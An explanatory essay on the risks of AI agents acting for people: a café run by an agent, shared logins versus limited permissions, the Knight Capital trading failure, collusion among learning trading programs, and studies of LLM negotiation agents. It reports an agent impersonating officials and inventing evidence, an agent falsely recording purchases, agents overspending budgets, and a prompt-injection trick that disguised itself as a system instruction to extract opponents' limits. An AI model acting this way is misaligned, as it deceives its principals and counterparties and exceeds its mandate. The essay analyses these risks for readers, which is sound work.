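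One café also cannot show how often agents invent evidence or impersonate people. By June the lab had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two manage the business. A barista told Nextgov/FCW that Mona used to be more relaxed and now checked the stock down to the box. Mona's behaviour towards officials might have changed too.

### A tax refund in Washington

Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, a federal technology office, described a more encouraging case at an event on 5 November 2026. The District of Columbia had wrongly withheld taxes from her, and she had spent months searching the city's website and submitting requests before she tried an AI agent. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the agent found that her refund was on hold until the city received a utility bill as proof of address. It requested the bill, uploaded it and followed up with the city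 by phone.

The agent removed much of the administrative burden from someone who says the city owed her money. Unlike Mona, it acted for one identifiable person in her own tax affairs, and the evidence it sent was a real bill from a third party, which a city employee could check against her name and address.

Gleason's story is no better verified than the lab's. It is her own account, she wants agents to use government services on people's behalf, and she had not yet confirmed that the refund would arrive. It is also unclear whether the city's staff knew during the phone call that they were dealing with software. If they thought they were speaking to Gleason, her agent misled them much as Mona misled the licensing office, though with Gleason's consent.

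An office needs to know who a person is and whether an agent may act for that person. Gleason herself pointed out that an agent with a user's login can have the same access as the user, even when the user wants it to do only a few things.

### What a shared login gives away

If an account holder gives an AI agent her password, the agent can do everything on the website that she can. She might have authorized only two actions to get help with one refund, but the website can't detect that limit from the password, which shows only that whoever entered it knows it. The table compares a shared login with a limited permission for a hypothetical tax account.

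| | Shared login | Limited permission |
|---|---|---|
| See the status of this year's refund | Yes | Yes |
| Upload proof of address | Yes | Yes |
| Read earlier tax returns | Yes | No |
| Send the refund to another bank account | Yes | No |
| File a new return | Yes | No |
| Who appears in the office's records | The taxpayer | The agent, acting for the taxpayer |
| How the taxpayer ends the access | By changing her password | By cancelling this permission |

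The taxpayer could tell the agent not to change her bank details, but the website would still allow it to. Mona's second impersonation shows that an instruction may do little to stop an agent that can still do what it was told not to do. Sharing a BankID would be worse, since it gives access to many unrelated services.

The shared login also makes it harder to find out what happened. If the refund goes to the wrong account, the office's records list the taxpayer as the person who changed the details. She may be unable to prove that an agent did it, and if she gave several agents the same password, she may not know which one was responsible. Changing the password shuts out all of them, including any she still needs.

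A limited permission would have to identify the agent separately from the person and list the acts it may perform. For the refund, the list could be "see the status of this claim" and "upload proof of address", and the permission could expire after a month. The office's system would have to block everything else, so that the limit did not depend on the agent remembering it or being honest. Different offices would also need technical standards for agent identity to recognise such permissions.

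Gleason also asked how people could revoke an agent's access and keep track of which tools they had authorised. A single page could list every active permission and let the user cancel any of them. Cancelling one would stop further actions but would not bring back a refund already sent to the wrong account. The user should therefore have to confirm any action that is hard to undo, such as changing bank details, at the moment the agent attempts it.

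The same page could show what each agent had done, if the office kept the record itself. An agent's own notes are not a safe substitute. Lichtenberg reports that when journalists at *Fortune* tested Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, with dozens of requests at once, it recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them.

These controls work on websites, but people and agents also use the phone and email. Someone answering a call from an agent would need a way to look up its permission, perhaps with a reference number. Without that, an agent that the website refuses can send an email signed with a person's name.

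Even a well-designed permission determines only what an agent may do. Mona was supposed to apply for outdoor seating, and permission to do that would have included uploading a sketch, but someone would still have had to check that the sketch matched the street.

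## Automated trading: the Knight Capital loss and learning algorithms that avoid competition

A stock exchange executes an order within a fraction of a second, and a firm that sent the order by mistake usually has to honour the trade, whereas the Stockholm police could reject Mona's sketch and wait for a better one. Trading firms have automated their decisions for decades, so finance has more experience than most fields with the harm fast software can do when nobody stops it.

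An investor who wants to buy shares sends a broker an order stating the company, the number of shares and often the highest price she will pay. The broker passes the order to an exchange, whose computers match it with someone else's order to sell. The seller is often a market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell. Brokers use software to split large orders into smaller ones and route each to a trading venue. A trader who owns shares is "long", and one who has sold shares without owning them, and must buy them later, is "short".

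### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight Capital Americas, a broker based in New Jersey, accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed Knight's failure of 1 August 2012 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

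Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent. An old function in SMARS called Power Peg also sent child orders, and it used a counter to stop once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

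In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. Its new code for the programme reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

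At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing Knight staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The wording may also have made the error look harmless, since Power Peg was a retired function and was supposed to be disabled.

Seven servers handled the morning's orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders after it had filled each parent order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS.

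Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing the latest change is a standard response to a software failure, but here it spread the fault to those servers, because incoming orders still carried the flag that started Power Peg in the older code.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

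Unlike Robodebt's program, which did what its designers had specified, Power Peg did something nobody at Knight wanted. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they had no quick way to find the cause and no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system.

### Checks before an order leaves the broker

The SEC had adopted the market access rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. The rule makes a broker responsible for the orders it sends to an exchange, whether its own or its customers'. The broker's controls must block an order before it goes out if it would exceed a credit or capital limit set in advance, or if its price, its size or an identical order just before it suggests a mistake. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

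Knight's checks for mistaken orders ran before SMARS, so they covered the 212 parent orders, which were fine, but not the millions of child orders. SMARS did cap how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders that Knight had received before the market opened, including these 212. Comparing the orders that entered SMARS with those that left it would have been enough to catch the error. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and ten child orders of 100 have been filled, a control that adds up the shares can block the eleventh.

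Knight's position limits failed because they were not connected to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted shares began to pile up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight relied on people to watch a program that showed positions only after the trades had happened. The program did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the episode in about a second, and one at $100 million would have ended it within a minute.

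Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

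Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident but did not ask a second technician to check eight servers, so the prospect of a loss does not reliably make firms take cheap precautions.

### Trading halts and the flash crash

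A broker's limits stop only that broker's orders. On 6 May 2010 American share indices, already down by about 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, although no firm had suffered a breakdown like Knight's. A joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator that September described how a fund company had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. Others have disputed how much this seller mattered, and American prosecutors later charged a trader in London over fake orders he had placed that day.

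A five-second halt on the futures exchange stopped the fall. Exchanges have since made more use of such pauses. All trading in US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Separate price bands protect individual stocks.

Halts give people time to find out whether prices are falling because of news or because of a faulty program. But they can backfire if traders rush to sell before the halt begins. China suspended its market-wide halts in January 2016, within a week of introducing them, after they appeared to have sped up the selling. Halts also respond only to prices, so they would not stop a firm from quickly buying unwanted shares at ordinary prices.

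### Cooperation without an agreement

Knight's software sent far too many orders, but learning algorithms could harm a market by trading too little, even with every program working as its owner intended. Firms collude when they hold back from competing so that they all earn more. In tacit collusion, they do this without agreeing to it.

Two traders might both know that a share is worth more than its price. If both buy eagerly, they push the price up and each earns 6 a day. If both hold back, each earns 10. If only one holds back, the other earns 15 that day. Traders who met only once would have little reason to hold back.

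If they meet every day, each may hold back because the other would respond to a betrayal by competing from then on. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a profit of 1 tomorrow is worth today. Holding back forever is worth 10/(1 − δ). Betraying the other trader is worth 15 today and 6 on every later day, or 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation lasts if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which gives:

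- δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)
- δ ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56

At a discount factor of 0.5, holding back is worth 20 and betrayal is worth 21, so cooperation breaks down. At 0.95, holding back is worth 200 and betrayal only 129. Fast trading programs trade against each other again so soon that their discount factor should be close to 1, which favours cooperation.

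Endless punishment is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that the traders compete for only two days after a betrayal and then go back to cooperating. The betrayer gains 5 at once and loses 4 on each of the next two days, so cooperation requires 4δ + 4δ² ≥ 5, or a discount factor of at least 0.72. One day of punishment would never be enough, because the betrayer would lose at most 4 after gaining 5.

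The calculation also assumes that each trader can see what the other did. But orders on an exchange are usually anonymous, and strangers' orders also move the price. The traders could still cooperate by treating any unusually large price movement as a betrayal, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. They would then sometimes punish each other for a stranger's trades, and if strangers moved the price often enough, the threat of punishment would no longer keep the two cooperating.

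### How trading programs learned to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether algorithms learn this kind of restraint by themselves. In each period of their simulated market, two speculators know the true value of a new asset that expires at the end of the period. "Noise traders" buy or sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more whenever the price is below its usual level. A market maker sets the price after seeing the speculators' and noise traders' combined orders, without knowing who placed which.

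Each speculator is a program that uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each order size in each situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. With 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After every trade the program updates one of them:

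- new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The 0.95 is the discount factor. At first the program picks order sizes at random, but over time it increasingly picks the size with the highest estimate. The programs cannot communicate and have no information about whom they are trading against.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each type of market and continued each one until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. They scored the speculators' profits on a scale from 0 (normal competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). The average score was well above 0 at every level of noise trading they tried. In a market with little noise trading, it was about 0.75. This meant profits only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel of these two speculators would have earned only about 13% more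 than competitors would. The extra profit came from other investors, who also faced prices that reflected the asset's true value less well and a market where their trades moved the price more.

When there was little noise and many investors ignored the news, the programs behaved as if they followed a price-trigger strategy. Dou and colleagues showed this by adding an unexpected order after training that moved the price against the speculators. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average trade did not change what they did next. After an order of 2.5% or more, both speculators traded aggressively in the next period, less so in the one after that, and then held back again. They reacted about as strongly to 2.5% as to 15%, which suggests a threshold. The best evidence is that the extra profit disappeared when the previous price was removed from the programs' tables, as it should if restraint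 depended on the threat of punishment.

In noisier markets, or where few investors ignored the news, prices revealed too little about the other speculator's orders for punishment to work. The programs still earned extra profits because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

To see how the flaw works, suppose a small order always earns 4, while a large one is equally likely to earn 20 or lose 10. The large order is better, earning 5 on average. A program starts with the correct estimate of 5 and, for simplicity, gives equal weight to its old estimate and the latest result. If its first large order loses 10, the estimate falls to −2.5. The program then switches to small orders, so it gets no new results that could correct the estimate. If the first large order earns 20 instead, the estimate rises to 12.5, and the program keeps placing large orders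 until a loss lowers the estimate. The program therefore corrects its estimate after good luck but not after bad luck. In the simulations, each new result had a weight of only 1%, and random experiments gave the programs further chances to correct their estimates, but with enough noise these did not suffice. Both speculators became too cautious, and each profited from the other's caution.

Changes to the market affect the two kinds of restraint differently:

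| | Restraint through punishment | Restraint through the learning flaw |
|---|---|---|
| More noise trading | Extra profits fall | Extra profits rise |
| More speculators | Extra profits fall | Extra profits fall |
| More weight on future profits | Extra profits rise | Little effect |

### Training time and realism

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. If each period lasted one second, that would take between 3.4 and about 8,500 years of American trading days. No firm would let software place random orders with real money for that long.

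Dou and colleagues reasonably answer that trading firms already train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them. But a firm has to invent the rivals in its simulator, and a program that has learned to compete less aggressively against a copy of itself may not do so against another firm's program that was trained elsewhere. Newer methods may also need much less training. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Frick (2026) found that one modern learning method reaches prices above the competitive level far sooner than Q-learning. But that result concerns sellers setting prices, who can usually see competitors' prices directly.

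The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. Its two speculators know the asset's value exactly, and no one can enter to compete for their profits. In a real market, high profits attract rivals, and both kinds of restraint weaken as the number of speculators grows. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) models a larger group of learning traders who also supply the market's liquidity, since modern markets don't clearly separate speculators from market makers.

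Nobody seems to have shown that real trading programs restrain one another in either way, and the study had not been peer reviewed when it came out. The closest evidence from outside a simulation comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

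American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, including in financial markets. Courts look for evidence of communication or a shared purpose, such as messages between competitors. A firm that merely watches its rivals and adapts to them does nothing illegal. This rule made sense when only people traded, because a judge can hardly order a business to ignore its competitors, and people find it difficult to sustain collusion without talking.

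In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to describing the simulations as collusion. He points out that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by what traders do: they earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense.

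The dispute is partly about what to call this behavior, and the law depends on the answer. Brown's objection is convincing for the learning flaw, because a program that avoids large orders after bad losses looks like any cautious trader, and no law obliges firms to trade aggressively. It is less convincing for punishment, where the programs respond to signs of competition in a way that makes competing unprofitable, much as a cartel does.

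Regulators could look for punishment by repeating the researchers' experiment. They would put competing firms' programs into a simulated market, add an unexpected order and see whether the programs retaliate. But they would need programs from several rivals at once, and firms guard their programs closely. The test would also miss the learning flaw. Banning programs from using past prices would stop the punishment, but it would do more harm than good because so many ordinary trading strategies use past prices.

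Existing safeguards offer little protection against trading programs that learn to avoid competing. Rules against market manipulation usually depend on what a trader intended. A broker's limits are meant to catch orders that are too large or too numerous, but these programs send smaller orders than they would if they competed.

### Trading agents based on language models

Q-learning programs start with almost no knowledge and learn from their own trades. An agent built on a language model has already learned from vast amounts of text, much of it also used to train its competitors' models. Regulators have therefore worried more about herding, in which many traders buy or sell the same thing at once.

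Markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are foolish, as long as their mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents with similar training data, or the same underlying model, may make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of misreading a news report and selling. If they err independently, about ten will sell, and the chance that more than 20 sell is less than one in a thousand. If all 100 rely on the same model and read the report the same way, the chance that they all sell is 10%. The average number of sellers is ten in both cases, so testing each fund's agent separately would not reveal the difference.

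Bank of England officials became more worried about AI in financial markets within about a year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month also considered what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

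These warnings are mostly about what agents might do later. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms mainly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The survey covered financial services in general, and the firms that took part may not be typical. Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. They are well placed to judge, though they also have an interest in believing their jobs are safe.

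The Bank has begun to study herding by experiment. In a letter to parliament in April 2026, Breeden rejected the charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). With Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, it is placing agents based on language models in a simulated market to see which design features lead them to herd. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, raised the possibility of a kill switch that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. A person approving the trades from Knight's router would have had to review about 1,500 a second.

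US Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised similar concerns on 16 November 2026, when he warned of herding, collusion and manipulation by self-learning algorithms, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He added that even properly authorised agents could accelerate a bank run if they moved their customers' money quickly.

The FCA has told firms that existing rules apply to AI agents. Under its guidance of 24 November 2026, a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if another company supplies it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Firms must also show that they can control their agents in real time and under stress. Knight would have failed that test because its monitoring program lagged when trading was heaviest.

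Guidance for firms does not cover amateurs who build their own agents. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* reports that American retail investors are connecting AI agents to their brokerage accounts, and that brokers such as Robinhood and Webull have made this easier. An executive at another broker, Moomoo, expected agents to account for a significant share of trading on its platform by the end of 2026. According to research cited in the article, the models tend to pick a few expensive, widely discussed companies, and they do not beat index funds. Sweden's financial regulator does not supervise agents that private individuals build for themselves. In March 2025, it and the European markets regulator warned that public AI tools have no duty to act in a customer's interest.

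In the United States, these investors' orders still have to pass their brokers' checks. A broker's limits should stop a single agent that goes wrong the way Power Peg did, but they would not stop thousands of agents from selling the same popular share on the same morning, because each order would be small enough to pass.

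## AI agents that negotiate for buyers and sellers

The price of a used bicycle, a flat or a supply contract often depends on what the buyer and seller tell each other. Researchers and companies have begun using AI agents to negotiate these deals, sometimes on both sides at once.

### Good deals, bad deals and forbidden ones

Ana is selling a bicycle and will accept 60 or more. Ben will pay up to 100. Economists call these limits reservation prices, and the difference between them, 40, is the surplus that the two can share by trading:

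- Ana's gain = price − 60
- Ben's gain = 100 − price

At a price of 90, Ana gets 30 of the surplus and Ben gets 10. At 70, Ana gets 10 and Ben gets 30. If they don't agree, neither gets anything.

Now suppose Ben sends an agent and tells it to pay no more than 100. If the agent agrees to 110, it breaches its mandate, and Ben is 10 worse off than if he had bought nothing. (Whether he has to pay anyway is a matter of contract law.) If it agrees to 99, it obeys him, but he gains only 1. A payment service that declines anything above 100 would stop the first deal but allow the second. Ben would probably never learn that Ana would have taken 60.

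### Agents that ignore their limits

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers told buyers to stay within budget and sellers not to sell below cost, and they cut off talks after 30 rounds.

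They repeated each negotiation with five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget no price could satisfy both sides, so the agents should have walked away. Some made a deal regardless:

| Model | Bought over budget (%) | Sold below cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| o4-mini | 3.0 | 0.3 |
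| o3 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Buyer agents overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. The researchers included these tight budgets partly to tempt the agents, so the rates would be too high for ordinary shopping. They are still high enough that a written instruction alone is not a reliable cap on spending. The sellers' breaches look more like giving in to pressure. The model o4-mini sold at a loss only when the buyer could not afford the wholesale cost, and even then only occasionally.

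Some buyers with plenty of money made a different mistake and paid more than the retail price, typically after the seller had asked about their budget. The researchers had told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did, and the seller then quoted a price close to it. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models avoided this error, while the other four overpaid to some degree.

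Zhu and colleagues also report that buyers with large budgets bargained less hard. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only make a permitted deal at a discount.

### Deception between agents

Instructions can also make an agent more effective, or more dishonest. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared only their instructions. The agents negotiated about 120,000 times over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The version later published in the journal PNAS covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a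 ruthless negotiator* (2026).

Inject+Voss, the agent that captured the most value for itself, did so by disguising a request for its opponents' private bargaining limits as an instruction from the system, and they answered. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. If Ana's agent did this to Ben's, it would learn that Ben could pay up to 100, and it could then hold out for 99.

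Opponents' ratings put Inject+Voss in the bottom 4% of agents, and because the ranking counted those ratings, it did not win overall. A real victim might never notice the trick and would have no way to rate the agent. The person who wrote the instructions reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that such techniques already influence commercial systems, but they do not document a case.

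The researchers had GPT-4.5 score every set of agent instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often but gained less from each deal, while dominant agents gained more. In the lease and job negotiations, the warm agents' extra deals more than made up for their smaller share. For example, a warm agent that closed nine out of ten negotiations and earned 12 points each time would total 108 points, while a harsh one that closed six and earned 16 each time would total 96.

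MIT Sloan claims in its press release that warm agents "consistently outperformed" ruthless ones, but omits that they took a smaller share of the value. Warmth was also not randomly assigned, so people who made their agents friendly may have written better instructions in other ways. The overall winner, NegoMate, told the model to prepare before each negotiation by setting goals, weighing each issue and deciding when to walk away. It also guarded that plan against opponents. NegoMate reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still ranked in the top tenth for the value it claimed.

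Agents also deceive without being told to. In Anthropic's experiment with its own employees, described below, one agent excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. The lie did no harm, but an agent might also lie about the goods it is selling, for example by inventing a reason why a bicycle has hardly been ridden.

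### Pressure and the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied whole markets instead of pairs of agents. The team built a simulated marketplace at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, asked businesses about prices and features, and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted particular items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating, and gained nothing unless the purchase included all of them.

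In one test, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented favorable reviews, warnings of food poisoning at competitors, or commands to any agent that read the page. This text had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it, although a strongly worded injected command still worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injected commands often diverted every payment to the business that wrote them. The fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

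All the models shared the weakness of accepting the first proposal they received, which they did in 60% to 100% of cases. They hardly ever took the third. Taking the first acceptable offer is sensible if delay would cause problems or the other offers are no better, but an agent that never waits can't find out whether a better one is coming. If Ben's agent accepts an offer of a bicycle at 90 and an identical one is offered a few seconds later at 70, Ben pays 20 more than he needed to. The habit also gives an advantage to businesses that reply quickly. A plumber who replies after finishing a job would lose nearly every customer to a firm whose agent answers at once.

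When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results given to customers' agents from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. The researchers suspect that agents given a longer list contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor proposal from one of them.

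### Losing to a better agent

An agent can follow its instructions, resist every trick and still get a worse deal because its opponent is more capable. Zhu and colleagues measured this loss by starting with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides and then replacing one side with a weaker model. In the 39 cases where every pairing they compared reached a deal, GPT-3.5 paid 2.1% more than DeepSeek-R1 as a buyer and received 14.1% less as a seller.

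These percentages apply to the price, so they understate the loss in surplus. If Ana would otherwise have sold the bicycle for 90, a 14% lower price is about 77, and her gain drops from 30 to 17. The average price in the comparison was about $1.4 million, so the real estate in the sample largely determined the result. The choice of seller model affected prices much more than the choice of buyer model did.

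Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, for under ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what price. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting them again. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

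Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people, only one of which counted. In two versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. In those mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its user around 12% on either side. In one striking case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

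Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 for Opus buyers. In the comparison of identical items, the buyer's model accounted for a difference of only $2.45, so much of this $5.55 gap probably comes from differences in what people bought.

The employees apparently did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the goods and prices that Opus had obtained, and 11 preferred Haiku's. A sample of 28 is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. Even if they did prefer Opus, these people could compare two results, while an ordinary customer would see only one.

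Employees who asked for hard bargaining got no measurable benefit from it. Instructions made a large difference in the competition, but the competitors had spent days testing and refining complete strategies, while the employees only mentioned a preference in a short interview. The employees were volunteers from one AI company, and Anthropic, which sells both models, benefits commercially from a result that favours the larger one. The price gap is still fairly credible because assignment was random and the statistics were published.

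### What newer models have changed

Agents' resistance to manipulation has improved the most. Tricks that worked on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, hardly affected Sonnet 4.5, released a year later. Progress on keeping to budgets is less clear. GPT-3.5 broke them more often than most later models, but the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini broke them more often than the older GPT-4o-mini.

Broader tests still found that agents often breached their duties to the principals they represented. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 1,764 consumer negotiations over matters such as refunds, bills and deposits. A simulated principal could withhold consent or tighten the agent's limits during the negotiation. Of all the agreements reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the principal, with rates ranging from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst.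 Depending on the model, agents revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

The simulated opponents exploited any such disclosure. When a simple rule-based agent added one sentence that revealed the limit, the surplus it won fell from 0.70 to zero. Without that sentence, rule-based agents handled 92% of the negotiations successfully and faithfully, compared with 75% for the best language model. Open-weight models usually trail the leading commercial ones, so agents built on those commercial models may do better.

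AI agents still tend to accept the first offer they receive. Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some of Microsoft's tests, although it had resisted every attempt at manipulation. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that frontier models acting for a seller still fixate on the bids they already have and neglect other possible buyers. The paper presents a training method meant to correct this, which suggests that the tendency is not a permanent limit of language models.

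Delay now seems to be a bigger problem than failure to agree. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, weak buyers sometimes kept asking for a discount until the 30 rounds ran out. In the simulated supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents closed 98.9% of deals but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretically rational negotiator. After subtracting the cost of delay, the researchers found that the agents had realised 66% of the possible surplus and the rational negotiator 96%. For Ana and Ben, that would leave about 26 of the 40 to share instead of 39. The loss depends on how much the researchers deducted for each round, and a few extra messages between agents would hardly matter to a person selling a bicycle.

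Nobody seems to have repeated Project Deal with newer models, so it is unknown whether the price gap between strong and weak models has narrowed. Better models would not necessarily close the gap, because it depends on how much stronger one agent is than the other.

### Walmart's smaller suppliers

Walmart was using automated negotiation before any of these experiments. Many of its supplier contracts are too small to justify a professional buyer's time, and it hired Pactum to negotiate with some of these suppliers through a chatbot. According to Chain Store Age, Pactum's analysts first map a "value function" for the negotiation, presumably a measure of how much each term is worth to Walmart. The chatbot then negotiates with the supplier and records the agreed terms in Walmart's systems.

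In a three-month pilot, a chatbot negotiated with suppliers of goods and services that Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services. ProcureCon Supply Chain, drawing on an article in the Harvard Business Review, reports that the pilot involved 89 suppliers and five buyers, and that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%. *Understanding Walmart’s Automated Supplier Negotiations*, apparently a copy of a Forbes article, adds that Walmart saved 1.5% on average and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

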